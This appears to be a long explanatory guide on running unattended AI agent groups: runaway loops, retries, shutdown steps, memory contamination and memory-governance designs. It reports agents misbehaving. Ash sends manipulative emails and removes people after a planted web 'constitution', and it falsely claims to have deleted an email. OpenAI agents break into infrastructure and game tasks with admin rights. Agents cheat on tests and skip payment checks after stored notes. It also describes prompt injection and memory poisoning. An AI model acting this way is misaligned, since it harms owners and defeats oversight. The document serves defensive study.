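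The February preprint of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) put the exchange at nine days or more, about 200 times its actual length. The team later checked the paper against its logs, and the resulting corrections are on the page *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*. The experiment had grown out of a false alarm. An owner saw two agents answering each other, mistook this for an endless loop and shut one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. A record of what started each message would probably have prevented both mistakes.

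In another test, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself because the chat server tagged them with its user ID. It posted its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. The confusion lasted about six minutes. An agent's own entries can therefore count towards R unless the program filters them out.

All the conversations in these tests ended without anyone stepping in. A model read each message and so had a chance to stop at every turn, whereas the background scripts had no built-in chance to do so. The study also found, somewhat reassuringly, that the agents rarely set up timers unless their owner told them to, and usually asked people for instructions even when they were supposed to act on their own.

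This evidence could overstate or understate the risk. The researchers looked for failures that can happen and did not estimate how often they do. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting several people use one agent. But scheduled jobs often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay, so the agents might have kept talking for longer with a working scheduler. Shapira and colleagues also cite work by Cemri and others, who found circular exchanges in seven frameworks for running groups of agents.

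### Retries on a task that has no solution

When an attempt fails, an agent usually tries again. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, R for retries is 1 − s and the agent makes 1/s attempts on average. A 20% chance of success means five attempts on average. If the task has no solution, R is 1 and the agent never stops trying.

Another of Cloudflare's code samples has this flaw. The agent orders a video from an outside service and checks whether it is ready, first after a minute and then at growing intervals of up to ten minutes. It stops when the service reports success or failure. If the service loses the order and reports neither, the agent will end up checking 144 times a day indefinitely, because the code counts the attempts but sets no maximum. This is ordinary code repeating one small request. A model that retries can change its method each time, and may eventually use one that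 the owner would never have allowed.

The cybersecurity test behind the message-board incident consists of 898 tasks built from real software flaws. According to OpenAI, 198 of them (22%) have never been solved by any model across many attempts. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given task that some model had solved.

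A task that no model has solved may still have a solution, although the test's developers had warned that some might not. Part of the gap also comes from timing, because an agent that solves its task is finished, while one that can't has the rest of its budget to look around. Even so, an owner should expect trouble from agents with nothing left to try, because those were the ones that went looking for other agents.

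OpenAI also varied how long agents could work by giving them different budgets of reasoning tokens, some far larger than its products allow. The share of agents that took part in the message board rose with the budget. OpenAI reports that the models rarely gave up on tasks and over time often turned to prohibited methods. Since OpenAI chose the budgets, the comparison is more direct evidence that extra working time leads agents to misbehave, though OpenAI's report does not rule out other differences between the groups.

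A timer can give an agent the same extra time in small pieces. Because OpenClaw's ten-minute limit applies to each half-hourly heartbeat and not to the whole task, an agent can spend up to eight hours a day on a hopeless item that stays on its checklist.

People rarely set impossible tasks on purpose. OpenAI blames unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors for some of the impossible tasks in its training runs. In one case, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had administrator rights, and used them to change the time. The training process then rewarded it for the result. In an office, a missing attachment or an expired password could also make an agent's task impossible.

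OpenAI has since tested some of the safeguards that were missing in July. In early experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test when they ran with the program and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. However, these safeguards do not set a point at which an agent should stop working on an impossible task.

### Instructions from a page that someone else controls

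Some agents fetch part of their instructions from the web each time they wake. For example, according to Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw*, an owner who signs an agent up for Moltbook, the discussion site for agents, adds an item to its heartbeat checklist. The item tells the agent to fetch the latest posts and engage with them, typically every 30 minutes to four hours. The item never changes, but what the agent does depends on what strangers have posted since its last visit.

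Irregular, an AI security company, describes the feed as an "unauthenticated control plane". A control plane is the part of a system that directs the other parts, and this one does not check who is sending the instructions. If an agent treats a post as an instruction and copies it into its own checklist, it will follow that instruction at every heartbeat, even if a moderator removes the post. Checklist items are short, so the agent is likely to leave out any warning that surrounded the original text.

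Whoever runs the site has even more reach. Irregular points out that a maintainer, or someone who has broken into the maintainer's account, could push a change to all connected agents. If every agent checks in at least every four hours, all of them will receive the change within four hours. Irregular describes this as a possibility and does not report an actual case.

Shapira and colleagues did try a version of it. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to the text in its memory file. The text was on a public web page that the researcher could edit. He later added a list of banned members and "holidays" with special rules, one of which told Ash to try to get other agents to shut down. Ash sent manipulative emails to Flux and removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also gave the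 link to another agent without being asked.

Ash refused to follow the rules about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded them, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The researcher prompted Ash to read the page each time. If a timer had made Ash check the page every half hour instead, the researcher would have had 48 chances a day to find wording that worked, without having to prompt it.

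An owner who needs instructions from an outside page can save a copy that the agent can read but not change. When the page changes, a person compares the new version with the old one before updating the copy. This delays updates, and it does not work for a live feed like Moltbook, which exists to supply new material. For a feed, the owner can limit what the agent can do during that wake-up, for example by letting it read and post but not send email or edit its checklist. The next section covers a separate problem, how false material from such a wake-up affects the agent's memory.

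### Limits and what each one misses

A spending cap stops all runs once the group has used a set amount of money or tokens. It is a good last resort because it works whatever the cause of the runaway, but it doesn't stop a runaway that uses little of either. The preprint of *Agents of Chaos* put the relay between Ash and Flux at about 60,000 tokens, which is less than one heartbeat with full history uses. A cap high enough for normal work would not have stopped the relay, or Ash's two background scripts, which would have used no tokens.

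A cap on tokens also doesn't limit other resources such as storage, which needs its own cap. Two agents in the study kept a growing file on a researcher who had asked them to remember all their conversations. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the mail server stopped working after the tenth. Neither agent had told its owner that space was running out.

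A wake-up quota limits the number of runs. If each of the 12 agents may have its 48 timed wake-ups and at most 20 others a day, the group cannot exceed 816 runs a day, whatever the value of R. The quota does not limit how long a run lasts or what happens in it. It can also block useful work, because chatter between agents in the morning may use up the quota before an urgent email arrives in the afternoon. Separate allowances for timers, outside events and other agents prevent this. The program should also log the wake-ups it refuses, because a quota that fills up every day suggests that R is near or above 1.

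Every recurring task should have an expiry date that only a person can extend. This has to include tasks that agents create, or agents can set up tasks that never expire. A task can still run for nothing until it expires. For example, a half-hourly task with a 30-day limit that becomes pointless after two days will run another 1,344 times. A task can also expire while people still rely on it, so the program should warn the owner some days ahead.

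An agent that is allowed to report that a task cannot be done can finish without solving it. In Cloudflare's project manager, a task can be marked as blocked, and a step in the plan can be marked as failed or skipped. When a step raises an error, the sample code marks it as failed and schedules nothing further. The agent's instructions should say that "cannot be done" is an acceptable result and ask for the reason, so that a person can fix the problem, such as a missing file or password.

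An agent may not take this option, as the persistence of OpenAI's agents suggests, or it may falsely report success. Ash once announced that it had deleted a secret email that was still in the owner's online mailbox. The program should therefore check the result itself where it can and set a maximum number of attempts. The right maximum depends on how often attempts succeed. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a limit of five stops about a third of solvable tasks before they succeed, and a limit of ten stops about a tenth.

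A reply limit caps how many rounds of answers an entry can set off. For the 12 agents, a limit of three rounds brings the average at p = 10% down to 4.6 entries. In the worst case, with every agent answering every entry, three rounds still produce 1,464 entries. Limiting how many agents an entry can wake helps more. If each entry wakes only one named agent, R cannot be higher than 1, and any chance that the agent stays silent brings it below 1. Agents can get round both limits by opening a new thread, so the program should count a new thread as a reply if an entry triggered the run that opened it.

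The program has to enforce reply limits, because agents cannot reliably do it themselves. During an argument with a researcher, the agent Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was "done responding". It had no way to block incoming messages, and it answered each time somebody new addressed it.

### A stop that reaches future timers

Stopping an agent takes more than ending its current runs. On Cloudflare's platform, an agent's stored schedules will wake it again, and the agents it hands work to have their own schedules. Cancelling the schedules may not be enough either. The sample project manager sets up its checks every time it starts, so if the owner cancels them and a colleague then opens the dashboard, the agent will wake and create them again.

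Stopping the agents completely therefore takes several steps. The first is to block new wake-ups, because an agent that is still running can create timers while the owner is deleting them.

1. Block new wake-ups from every source, including email, web requests and other agents.
2. End the runs in progress.
3. Cancel all stored schedules, including those of agents that received work from others.
4. Remove any start-up code or checklist item that would create the schedules again.
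5. Find and end background scripts that the agents started.
6. Tell outside services to stop calling the agents. A test pipeline that reports back when it finishes, for example, holds an address that can wake an agent hours later.
7. Wait for longer than the longest interval between timers, then check that nothing has run.

The owner should test the stop before it is needed. One way is to have an agent set up a recurring job that writes the time to a file every five minutes, and a background script that does the same to a second file. After the stop, neither file should change. If the first file keeps changing, the stop missed the recurring job, and if the second does, it missed the script.

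Stopping the agents doesn't change the shared record, so the first agent to wake afterwards may find an unanswered request or an instruction for any reader to restart a job. Before allowing wake-ups again, the owner should read the latest entries and close any requests for more work. The owner should then start one agent and watch what it does before starting the other eleven.

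## Measuring what unattended running puts into memory

Limits on wake-ups and spending control how much a group of agents runs, but not what each run writes down. Two experiments from 2026 measured how stored material changes what agents do later. In one, agents read false claims on a discussion site during heartbeats and later passed them on to their users. In the other, notes about everyday work led to unsafe replies even though nobody tried to mislead the agents.

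### Contamination, prompt injection and memory poisoning

Contamination occurs when something an agent has stored makes its later behaviour worse. It can happen with or without an attacker, and it is easy to confuse with two kinds of attack.

In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a line in an email might tell the agent to forward all invoices to a new address. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) attributes the problem to systems that don't reliably separate data from instructions. An injection can do damage within one run and leave nothing in memory.

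In memory poisoning, an attacker plants text in an agent's memory so that it takes effect later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) describes how an unrelated, innocent request can activate the text.

The terms overlap. If a hidden instruction makes an agent save a false bank account number, and the agent later pays that account, the event is prompt injection, memory poisoning and contamination. But if an accurate note about one client turns up in an email to another client, that is contamination without an attack, and a filter for hidden commands would not flag the note.

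### How a false claim gets from a heartbeat into an answer

Zhang and colleagues divide the path into exposure, memory and behaviour. In their example, an agent checks its owner's email in the background and finds a message, apparently from a colleague, that recommends a particular version of some software. The owner never reads the message. Several days later the owner asks the agent to install the software, and the agent picks that version because the recommendation is in its memory.

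In the version of OpenClaw studied, exposure easily leads to memory because a heartbeat runs in the same session as the owner's conversation. Whatever the agent reads during a 3 a.m. heartbeat is still in its session context when the owner asks a question at 9 a.m.

The owner is unlikely to know that the agent read anything, because the chat window hides the tool calls, their results and the all-clear. The all-clear means only that the agent found nothing urgent, so a software recommendation that seems useful but not urgent can enter the session without anything appearing in the chat window.

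If the agent then saves the claim, the claim usually loses its provenance, the record of which run wrote it and what source it came from. When an owner asks the agent to search the web, the agent is likely to include a link, so the owner can check the page and reject the claim. A note saved from a heartbeat may record only that version 3.2.1 is stable. When the agent repeats the note a week later, the claim looks like something the agent knows. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering and compare it to people remembering a fact but forgetting that an unreliable person told them.

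Summaries can have the same effect. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) calls it "memory laundering" when a summary transforms stored material and the agent later reuses the result.

### Testing the path on a copy of Moltbook

Zhang and colleagues built MissClaw, a private copy of the agent discussion site Moltbook, to test the path without misleading real people's agents. They wrote nine false posts. Three recommended versions of real software packages that have known security flaws, three promoted the riskier of two invented financial services, and three praised academic papers that don't exist. After an agent read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a related task, such as recommending a version or listing the key papers on a subject.

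The experiment used five agents with different personas: bold, cheerful, curious, wise and skeptical. All five ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and the same model judged whether each answer followed the false post.

The first test took place within one session. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the bold agent gave a misled answer in 61% of runs and the skeptical agent in 17%. The average for all five agents was 47%. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's status, and without it the effect fell sharply even when a moderator had written the post. This is a risk for owners, since anyone can open several accounts and make them agree.

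Letting the agents search the web while they answered lowered the average only from 47% to 44%, partly because an agent could choose not to search, or could search and still trust the post.

The researchers then tested whether the claims would survive into a new session. They gave each agent some unrelated tasks, asked it to save its notes, ended the session and started a new one. They varied how strongly they asked the agent to save its notes. In a further test, the false post was one of 20 on the page, and the other 19 were harmless.

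| Request before the session ended | Saved, false post alone | Wrong answer later, false post alone | Saved, 1 false post in 20 | Wrong answer later, 1 false post in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Jot down anything interesting | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Save what you learned today | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Save everything important | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Review the whole session and save useful findings | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

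These rates are without web search. With search, the 76% fell to 42% and the 18% to 11%. The percentages are consistent with 45 runs per setting (five agents, each run once on nine cases), so the smaller figures are rough. An observed 18% could come from a true rate between about 9% and 31%.

The top row is a check on the experiment. When nobody asked the agents to save anything, none saved the false claim and none gave a misled answer in the new session. The wrong answers in the other rows therefore almost certainly came from the saved notes, not from gaps in the model's knowledge.

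The lower rows, rather than the zeros, are the relevant ones for unattended groups like the 12 agents in the earlier example. Those agents write two entries in the shared notebook at every wake-up, so their instructions contain a standing request to save something.

Mixing the false posts with ordinary ones greatly reduced the rates, but an agent on a timer reads posts every day. If it is casually asked at the end of each day to jot down anything interesting, and each day carries an independent 9% chance of saving a false claim, the chance that it saves at least one within 30 days is about 94%. The researchers chose to make one in 20 posts false. Real feeds may contain far fewer false posts, which would lower the chance.

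### Why the peak rates can't be multiplied

The highest rates Zhang and colleagues report are 61% for influence within a session, 91% for saving to long-term memory and 76% for influence across sessions. These rates cannot be multiplied as if they were three successive steps, because the product, 42%, does not correspond to anything in the experiment.

The 61% is for one persona that answered in the same session, so it did not depend on saving. The 91% is the share of runs in which the agents saved the claim after the strongest request. The 76% covers every step from reading the post to giving a wrong answer in a new session, so it already accounts for runs in which the agent saved nothing.

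A more informative measure is the share of saved claims that led to a wrong answer. It was about 83% after the strongest request (76% out of 91%) and between 61% and 67% after the weaker ones. All of these are above the 47% average for agents that answered straight after reading the same posts. A claim may gain authority once it becomes the agent's own note, as source laundering would predict. But agents may also have saved mainly the claims that already convinced them, and the experiment wasn't designed to tell these explanations apart.

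When the false post was one of 20, the saved claim led to a wrong answer in 8 of 13 runs (about 62%). Dilution therefore protected the agents mostly because they saved fewer false claims.

### What the February fix changed

The experiments used the 24 January 2026 release of OpenClaw. On 16 February, a developer proposed a fix for the text that heartbeats leave in the session. According to its description, *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns*, the program now records the size of the transcript before each heartbeat. If the run ends with the all-clear, an empty reply or a duplicate, it cuts the transcript back to that size, so the next conversation starts without that text.

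The cut doesn't happen when a heartbeat ends in a new alert, so everything the agent read in that run stays in the session. The cut also applies only to the transcript. If the agent wrote a claim into a memory file during the run, the claim stays in the file, but after the cut the transcript no longer shows where it came from.

Nobody has published a repeat of the experiments on the corrected version, so it is unknown how the fix affects the measured rates. OpenClaw later added a rule against promoting heartbeat output to the long-term memory file, which further restricts how that output can reach memory. Neither change would obviously stop an agent from writing to a separate notebook with an ordinary file tool.

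### Why counting incidents over time misleads

The posts in MissClaw were deliberately false. An owner also needs to know whether memory does harm when everything in it is genuine. The obvious test is to count the agent's mistakes each month and see whether they increase.

In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues show why this fails. They ran an email agent on 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, from the mailbox of one employee of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The number of unsafe replies, such as leaks of private information or promises the agent had no authority to make, kept rising, but it also rose for an agent with no memory.

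As the company approached collapse, more emails arrived and their subjects became more sensitive. An owner who had switched on the agent's memory in January 2000 and watched the incident count would have blamed the memory for incidents partly caused by this change in the emails. A running total is also a poor measure because it can never go down.

### Fixed probes and memory snapshots

Their solution was to keep the questions the same and change only the memory. A probe is a test request, such as an email that asks for a patient's next appointment. A snapshot is a copy of the memory as it stood after a certain number of interactions. For each snapshot, the researchers:

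1. Reset the agent and replayed the first ℓ interactions to build up its memory.
2. Gave the agent a fixed set of 40 probes and kept the memory read-only, so that no probe could leave a trace for the next one.
3. Gave the same probes to an agent with the same model and settings but no memory.
4. Repeated the procedure with a longer memory, in steps of 200 interactions.

A reply counts as a memory-induced violation only if it is unsafe, the matching reply without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something in memory. Let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if this happens for probe x after ℓ interactions, and 0 if it doesn't. For a memory design a and n probes, the memory-induced violation rate is the average:

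q_a(ℓ) = [U(x₁, ℓ) + U(x₂, ℓ) + … + U(xₙ, ℓ)] / n

If 4 of the 40 probes produce such a violation after 200 interactions and 12 do after 2,000, the rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. The probes are the same both times, so the inbox can't have caused the rise.

The tracing requirement matters because models don't always give the same reply twice. Suppose a request went wrong 20% of the time with or without memory. In 16% of paired runs (0.2 × 0.8), the run with memory would be unsafe and the run without it safe, purely by chance. The measure also leaves out any benefit of memory, since the rate doesn't fall when memory prevents a mistake.

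### Rates for different kinds of memory

Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs on the Enron mail and on two invented streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one set in a medical practice and the other in a university registrar's office. The rate usually rose as the memory grew, but by very different amounts.

The rate stayed nearly flat, often between 0.1 and 0.2, for a design that keeps only the most recent items. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented streams for four designs that can retrieve old material that resembles the current request. One of the four was Generative Agents, from which OpenClaw's developers took their method of ranking notes. On the Enron mail, the rates were lower, roughly 0.05 to 0.15, and the designs ranked similarly.

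Old material in memory can cause trouble when a similar request comes from a different person. In the registrar data, a student named James Wong asked whether another student, James Wang, had resolved his enrolment problem. The agent had a message about Wang's immigration status in memory and told Wong that the matter had been settled.

Summaries add another source of error. In one example, the memory held two emails about severance pay, £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another. The agent's summary gave the range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in no email.

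The researchers also shuffled the interactions before building the memory. Most designs still got worse as the memory grew, so the amount and kind of stored content seem to matter more than the order it arrives in.

These rates don't predict how often an agent will fail in ordinary work, for two reasons. First, the main probes were requests that had already caused a violation for at least one design in a trial run. Rates on randomly chosen requests also rose, but they were lower. Second, the model that judged the replies was too strict. In a sample of 855 pairs of replies, it found 161 memory-induced violations, and a human reviewer agreed with only 81. For the registrar data, the reviewer agreed with 29%.

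Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise all the rates equally and can't produce the upward trend. This is plausible for most of the errors, but less certain for the 16% of disagreements in which the judge mistook a person's own data for somebody else's. A longer memory contains more of that person's data to retrieve, so this mistake could become more common as memory grows.

Their test of OpenClaw avoids the problem because it needs no judge. The researchers put fake passwords in the agent's files and used a program to search for those passwords in its replies, the files it wrote and its tool log. Each of the 20 probes involved a routine developer task, such as running a health check, and the agent's memory contained its own earlier instructions for that task. Following those instructions carelessly would expose a password. They kept the instructions the same and added up to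 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around them.

The tests covered four models on OpenClaw and a similar program, SecLaw, in seven combinations. The violation rate rose with the length of the memory in all seven, most steeply for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 levelled off at 0.10 on OpenClaw but reached 0.30 on SecLaw. With 20 probes, those rates amount to two failures and six, so the exact difference may not mean much. The rise across all seven combinations is stronger evidence. No agent pointed out that it was doing something unsafe.

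The researchers suggest that a large volume of notes distracts the model from its safety instructions, and that routine talk of settings and passwords makes exposing them seem normal. They didn't test these explanations separately.

### When a single request becomes a rule

Notes can also do harm by leaving out the limits of what someone said. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026), agents carried out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

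The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a simulated task where a mistake would be serious, such as a large payment. Without memory, the agents skipped the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped it in 66% to 81% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. One agent sent a simulated payment run of $1.2 million to an unverified account.

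In a sample of 599 notes, 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. The wording was only part of the problem, because the two models still skipped the check in 10% to 60% of runs when the researchers loaded the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note.

Notes from legitimate work had a similar effect. With notes from repairing outdated software tests in its memory, Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 74% of runs on coding problems that could be passed only by breaking the specification, compared with 29% without memory. The newer model Fable 5 was barely affected, so owners can't assume a result for one model holds for another.

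Liang and colleagues also found that a model's rating of how broad a note was didn't consistently predict how dangerously the agent would act. So even if an owner reads the notes and finds nothing alarming, they still have to test what agents do with them.

### A warning before the reply

A memory-induced violation can happen only if the agent has retrieved something harmful, so a program can screen the retrieved notes before the agent replies. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the request with those notes to see, for example, whether both concern the same person. It caught 97.0% of the violations in the medical data and 98.4% in the registrar data. If the monitor flags a problem, the program can remove the suspicious notes, have the agent reply without memory, or pass the request on for checking.

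The monitor also raised many false alarms. The published scores imply that only about 54% of its warnings in the medical data and 40% in the registrar data were correct. In ordinary work, where violations are rarer than among difficult probes, the share of correct warnings would probably be lower. The monitor learned from the same strict judge, so some of the violations it caught weren't real.

### What a shared record adds

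Both main experiments tested agents one at a time. Zhang and colleagues gave each run its own section of MissClaw, and Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied agents that each had their own memory. Neither measured what happens when 12 agents write to one notebook, but their results suggest several ways sharing a memory changes the risk.

The most direct effect of sharing a memory is that each agent is exposed to what all the others read. Suppose each of 12 agents has a 1% chance per day of saving a false claim. With separate memories, an agent would go about 100 days, on average, before saving one. With a shared notebook, the chance that at least one agent saves a false claim is about 11% per day, so all 12 would be exposed to one after about nine days on average.

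The notebook also fills faster. At 1,152 entries a day, the group writes as many entries in three and a half days as each invented stream had interactions. If an entry averages 50 tokens, the notebook passes the 20,000 tokens of the OpenClaw test in a little over eight hours.

A claim's source becomes harder to trace because the claim can pass through several agents. For example, one agent might copy a false claim from a web page into the notebook, and three others might rely on it and record what they did. A fifth agent would then find four entries that agree, although all of them go back to one page. In MissClaw, this kind of agreement misled agents most. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) reports that nearly all the language-model agents it tested were highly vulnerable to collective false memories, especially on ambiguous or specialised subjects.

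An agent may also have no other evidence to check its memory against. In *MemDoctor* (2026), researchers altered facts in an agent's memory and tracked the effect on its answers. At the end of the conversation, 80% of the altered facts were still in memory. The altered facts raised the failure rate by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. If the 12 agents keep everything they know in one notebook, they may have no second source to check a false entry against.

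Notes that are true and harmless for one agent may be wrong for another. If an agent handling one client saves that client's prices, an agent handling a competitor can retrieve them. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which one user's information reached another because the search covered all users' entries. Permission spreads in the same way. An owner who tells one agent to delete old drafts without asking may end up with 12 agents that do so.

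Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, studied how one user's harmless interactions can contaminate another user's results when an agent keeps a shared state for both. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that malicious content spreads more readily through shared memories than through separate ones. They also cite a study of biased records in a shared memory that found no level of contamination that was safe for later agents.

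Sharing can also help, because one agent may notice another's mistake. In a test described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), researchers corrupted messages between agents. Groups that passed work along a chain or through a hierarchy completed about 3% of their tasks, while groups of equals completed 53%, because the correct information could still reach them by another path. A notebook offers this protection only if agents also check the original sources.

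### Running the snapshot test on the notebook

The owner of the 12 agents can adapt the snapshot method to measure the effect of the notebook directly.

1. Save a dated copy of the notebook regularly, for example after 1, 7, 14 and 28 days. At the usual rate, these copies will hold 1,152, 8,064, 16,128 and 32,256 entries. Also save a copy before and after any process that condenses the notes. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) mentions an agent that worked reliably for weeks and then got worse, without any obvious sign, after its memory was condensed.
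2. Write 40 probes based on the agents' real work. Choose 20 at random from past requests and aim the other 20 at likely failures, such as a question from one client that resembles another client's case, or a payment that needs approval. Report the two halves separately, since only the random half says anything about ordinary work.
3. For each probe, write down in advance what would count as a violation. The safe response should be possible without the notebook, or the comparison with an empty notebook won't be fair. Fake passwords and invented client details make some violations easy to find with a text search.
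4. Set up a test environment with no timers and no connection to real email, payments or websites. The agents need working imitations of these tools, so that the owner can see what they would have done.
5. Run each probe in a fresh session with an empty notebook and with each of the four copies. Keep the model, the instructions and the agents' private notes the same throughout, make the notebook read-only and discard anything a run writes elsewhere. Let the agents load and search the notebook as they normally do.
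6. Run every combination three times. With 40 probes and five versions of the notebook, this makes 600 runs, about as many as the group's 576 wake-ups in a normal day.
7. For each probe that goes wrong with the notebook and not without it, find the entry responsible. Delete that entry from a copy and run the probe again. If the violation disappears in repeated runs, the entry probably caused it.

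Forty probes give only a rough estimate. If 12 of them produce a violation, the true rate for requests of that kind could be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. If none do, it could still be as high as 7%. The comparison between copies is more reliable than either figure because every copy gets the same probes. The owner should also count the probes that go wrong only with the empty notebook, since these show where the notebook prevents mistakes.

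Another comparison can separate the effect of sharing a memory from the effect of having a long one. One agent writes 96 entries a day, so in 12 days it writes 1,152, as many as the whole group writes in one day. The owner gives the agent the same probes twice, once with its own 12 days of entries and once with the group's entries from one day. If it does worse with the group's entries, the extra harm comes from what the other agents wrote, not from the number of entries. The comparison works only if every entry names the agent that wrote it.

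The test uses a read-only notebook, so it can't show how a mistake spreads when agents copy it. To measure that, the owner can put one made-up fact into a disposable copy of the notebook, allow writing, and let the 12 agents run on it for a simulated day. Searching for the fact afterwards shows how many entries repeat it and how many still cite the original as their source. The owner can then make that copy read-only and run the 40 probes again.

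## Deciding what may enter the shared record

The snapshot test finds harmful entries only after the agents have started using them. An owner can keep some of these entries out, and limit the effect of others, by setting rules for each kind of entry in advance. Ding and colleagues describe stored information along six axes, which the owner can use as a checklist.

An entry's *authority* is whatever permits it to influence an action. Any agent can write that refunds under £100 need no approval, but agents should act on the note only if it comes from someone entitled to decide that. Ding and colleagues hold that authority may narrow over time but must never silently widen. If the owner withdraws a permission, the permission should stop working even if a copy of it survives.

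An entry's *scope* is which users, agents, tasks and tools may use it, and when. A summary can widen the scope by accident, for example by combining two clients' prices in an entry that both clients' agents can read.

*Actionability* describes how an agent would use an entry, whether as evidence, a preference, a policy, a procedure or a commitment to do something. A wrong procedure does damage as soon as an agent follows it, whereas an agent can weigh wrong evidence against better evidence. The more directly an entry leads to action, the stricter the other rules should be.

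*Mutability* is whether an entry can change, fade or be replaced by a newer one. When a client moves, the notebook should mark the old address as replaced but keep it, because somebody may need to know why a parcel went there. *Provenance*, the record of where an entry came from, must stay with the entry each time it is rewritten. *Recoverability* is whether the owner can undo the entry and what followed from it.

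Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability, 112 with recoverability and only 72 with authority. An owner will therefore find more guidance on updating notes than on deciding which notes may lead to a payment.

For the group of 12 agents, the rules might look like this. The periods are only examples.

| Kind of entry | Who may write it | Who may read it | How agents may use it | How long it lasts | How the owner withdraws it |
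|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim from a web page or email | Any agent, with a link to the source | Agents on the same task | As evidence | 7 days | Withdraw it and whatever came from it |
| Report of finished work | The program, from its tool log | All agents | As evidence | 90 days | Add a correction |
| Fact about a client | Agents that handle the client | The same agents | As evidence | Until a newer fact replaces it | Mark it as wrong and check recent work for the client |
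| Request to another agent | Any agent | The agent it names | As a request, within existing permissions | 1 day | Cancel it and stop any run working on it |
| Procedure | Any agent may propose one, but the owner approves it | Agents that have the necessary tools | As steps to follow | Until a tool changes | Disable it and check the runs that used it |
| Permission or standing rule | The owner | The agents it names | As an instruction | Until a date the owner sets | Revoke it in the program as well as the notebook |

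The program should write the reports of finished work, because agents sometimes claim success falsely. It should also classify each entry. Otherwise an agent that has read a malicious web page could file the page's instructions as a standing rule.

### A check before writing and a filter before reading

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of software between agents and their memory, called Stability and Safety Governed Memory (SSGM). The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiments, so there are no measured rates to judge it by.

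According to the abstract, a consistency check, decay over time and access rules all apply before an entry is stored. In the detailed design, only the consistency check does. The other two filter what an agent can read later, so an out-of-date or private entry stays on disk, where an agent with an ordinary file tool might read it, bypassing the filter.

The consistency check compares a proposed entry, ΔM, with a protected set of core facts, M_core. It rejects the entry if the two cannot both be true:

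ΔM ∧ M_core ⊨ ⊥

If the core facts include a client's 30-day payment term, the check should reject an entry that gives the term as 14 days. But it will accept a false claim about anything the core facts don't cover. Lam and colleagues also warn that a strict check can reject genuine changes, such as a new address, and that checking every entry takes time.

For decay, they use a formula that lowers an entry's weight w as the time t since its last successful retrieval grows:

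w(t) = exp(−(t/η)^κ)

η sets how fast an entry's weight falls, and κ sets the shape of the curve. The filter hides the entry when its weight drops below a chosen threshold. With η at 7 days, κ at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the filter hides an entry after 4.9 days without use.

This rule would work badly in the notebook. The clock restarts each time any of the 12 agents retrieves an entry, so a false claim that many agents rely on would never expire. It would be safer to measure the time since somebody last checked the entry against its source.

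SSGM also keeps a permanent log of raw observations, so the program can rebuild the working memory when summaries have drifted. In Lam and colleagues' example, repeated summaries turn "I like mild spicy food" into a love of very spicy food. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, T rewritings can add an error of up to Tε. Rebuilding from the log after every N rewritings limits the total to about Nε, if the rebuild is accurate. But the log also preserves false claims that an agent copied from a web page, and a rebuild would bring them back unless the log marks them as withdrawn.

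### Approving an exact value for one tool

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built and tested a stricter gate, *PerMIT*, which trusts only what the user has typed and what a reviewer has approved. It puts web pages, files and the results of tool calls into an untrusted store.

The system divides the work between a planning model, which uses the tools but cannot read the untrusted store, and a reading model, which searches the store but has no tools. When the planning model needs something from the store, it receives a label that reveals nothing about the contents.

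Suppose a user asks the agent to email a dentist's phone number to her sister. The agent found the number on a web page that also contained a hidden instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. The planning model puts the label where the number should go, without reading the text behind it. Before the email tool runs, the gate shows the reviewer that exact text, its source and the user's request. The reviewer approves the text if it is the phone number and can reject it if it is the hidden instruction.

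An approval covers that exact text and that one tool. The agent can email the same number again without asking, but it needs a new approval before using the number with another sensitive tool. The approval is not tied to a task, purpose or date. An agent could combine an account number approved for one payment with an amount approved for another, and nobody would have reviewed the resulting payment as a whole.

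Jiang and colleagues prove two properties of this design. The first, action integrity, means that every value reaching a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or approved for that tool. The second, reasoning integrity, compares two runs in which the user types the same things and the random choices are the same, while the untrusted stores may differ in any way:

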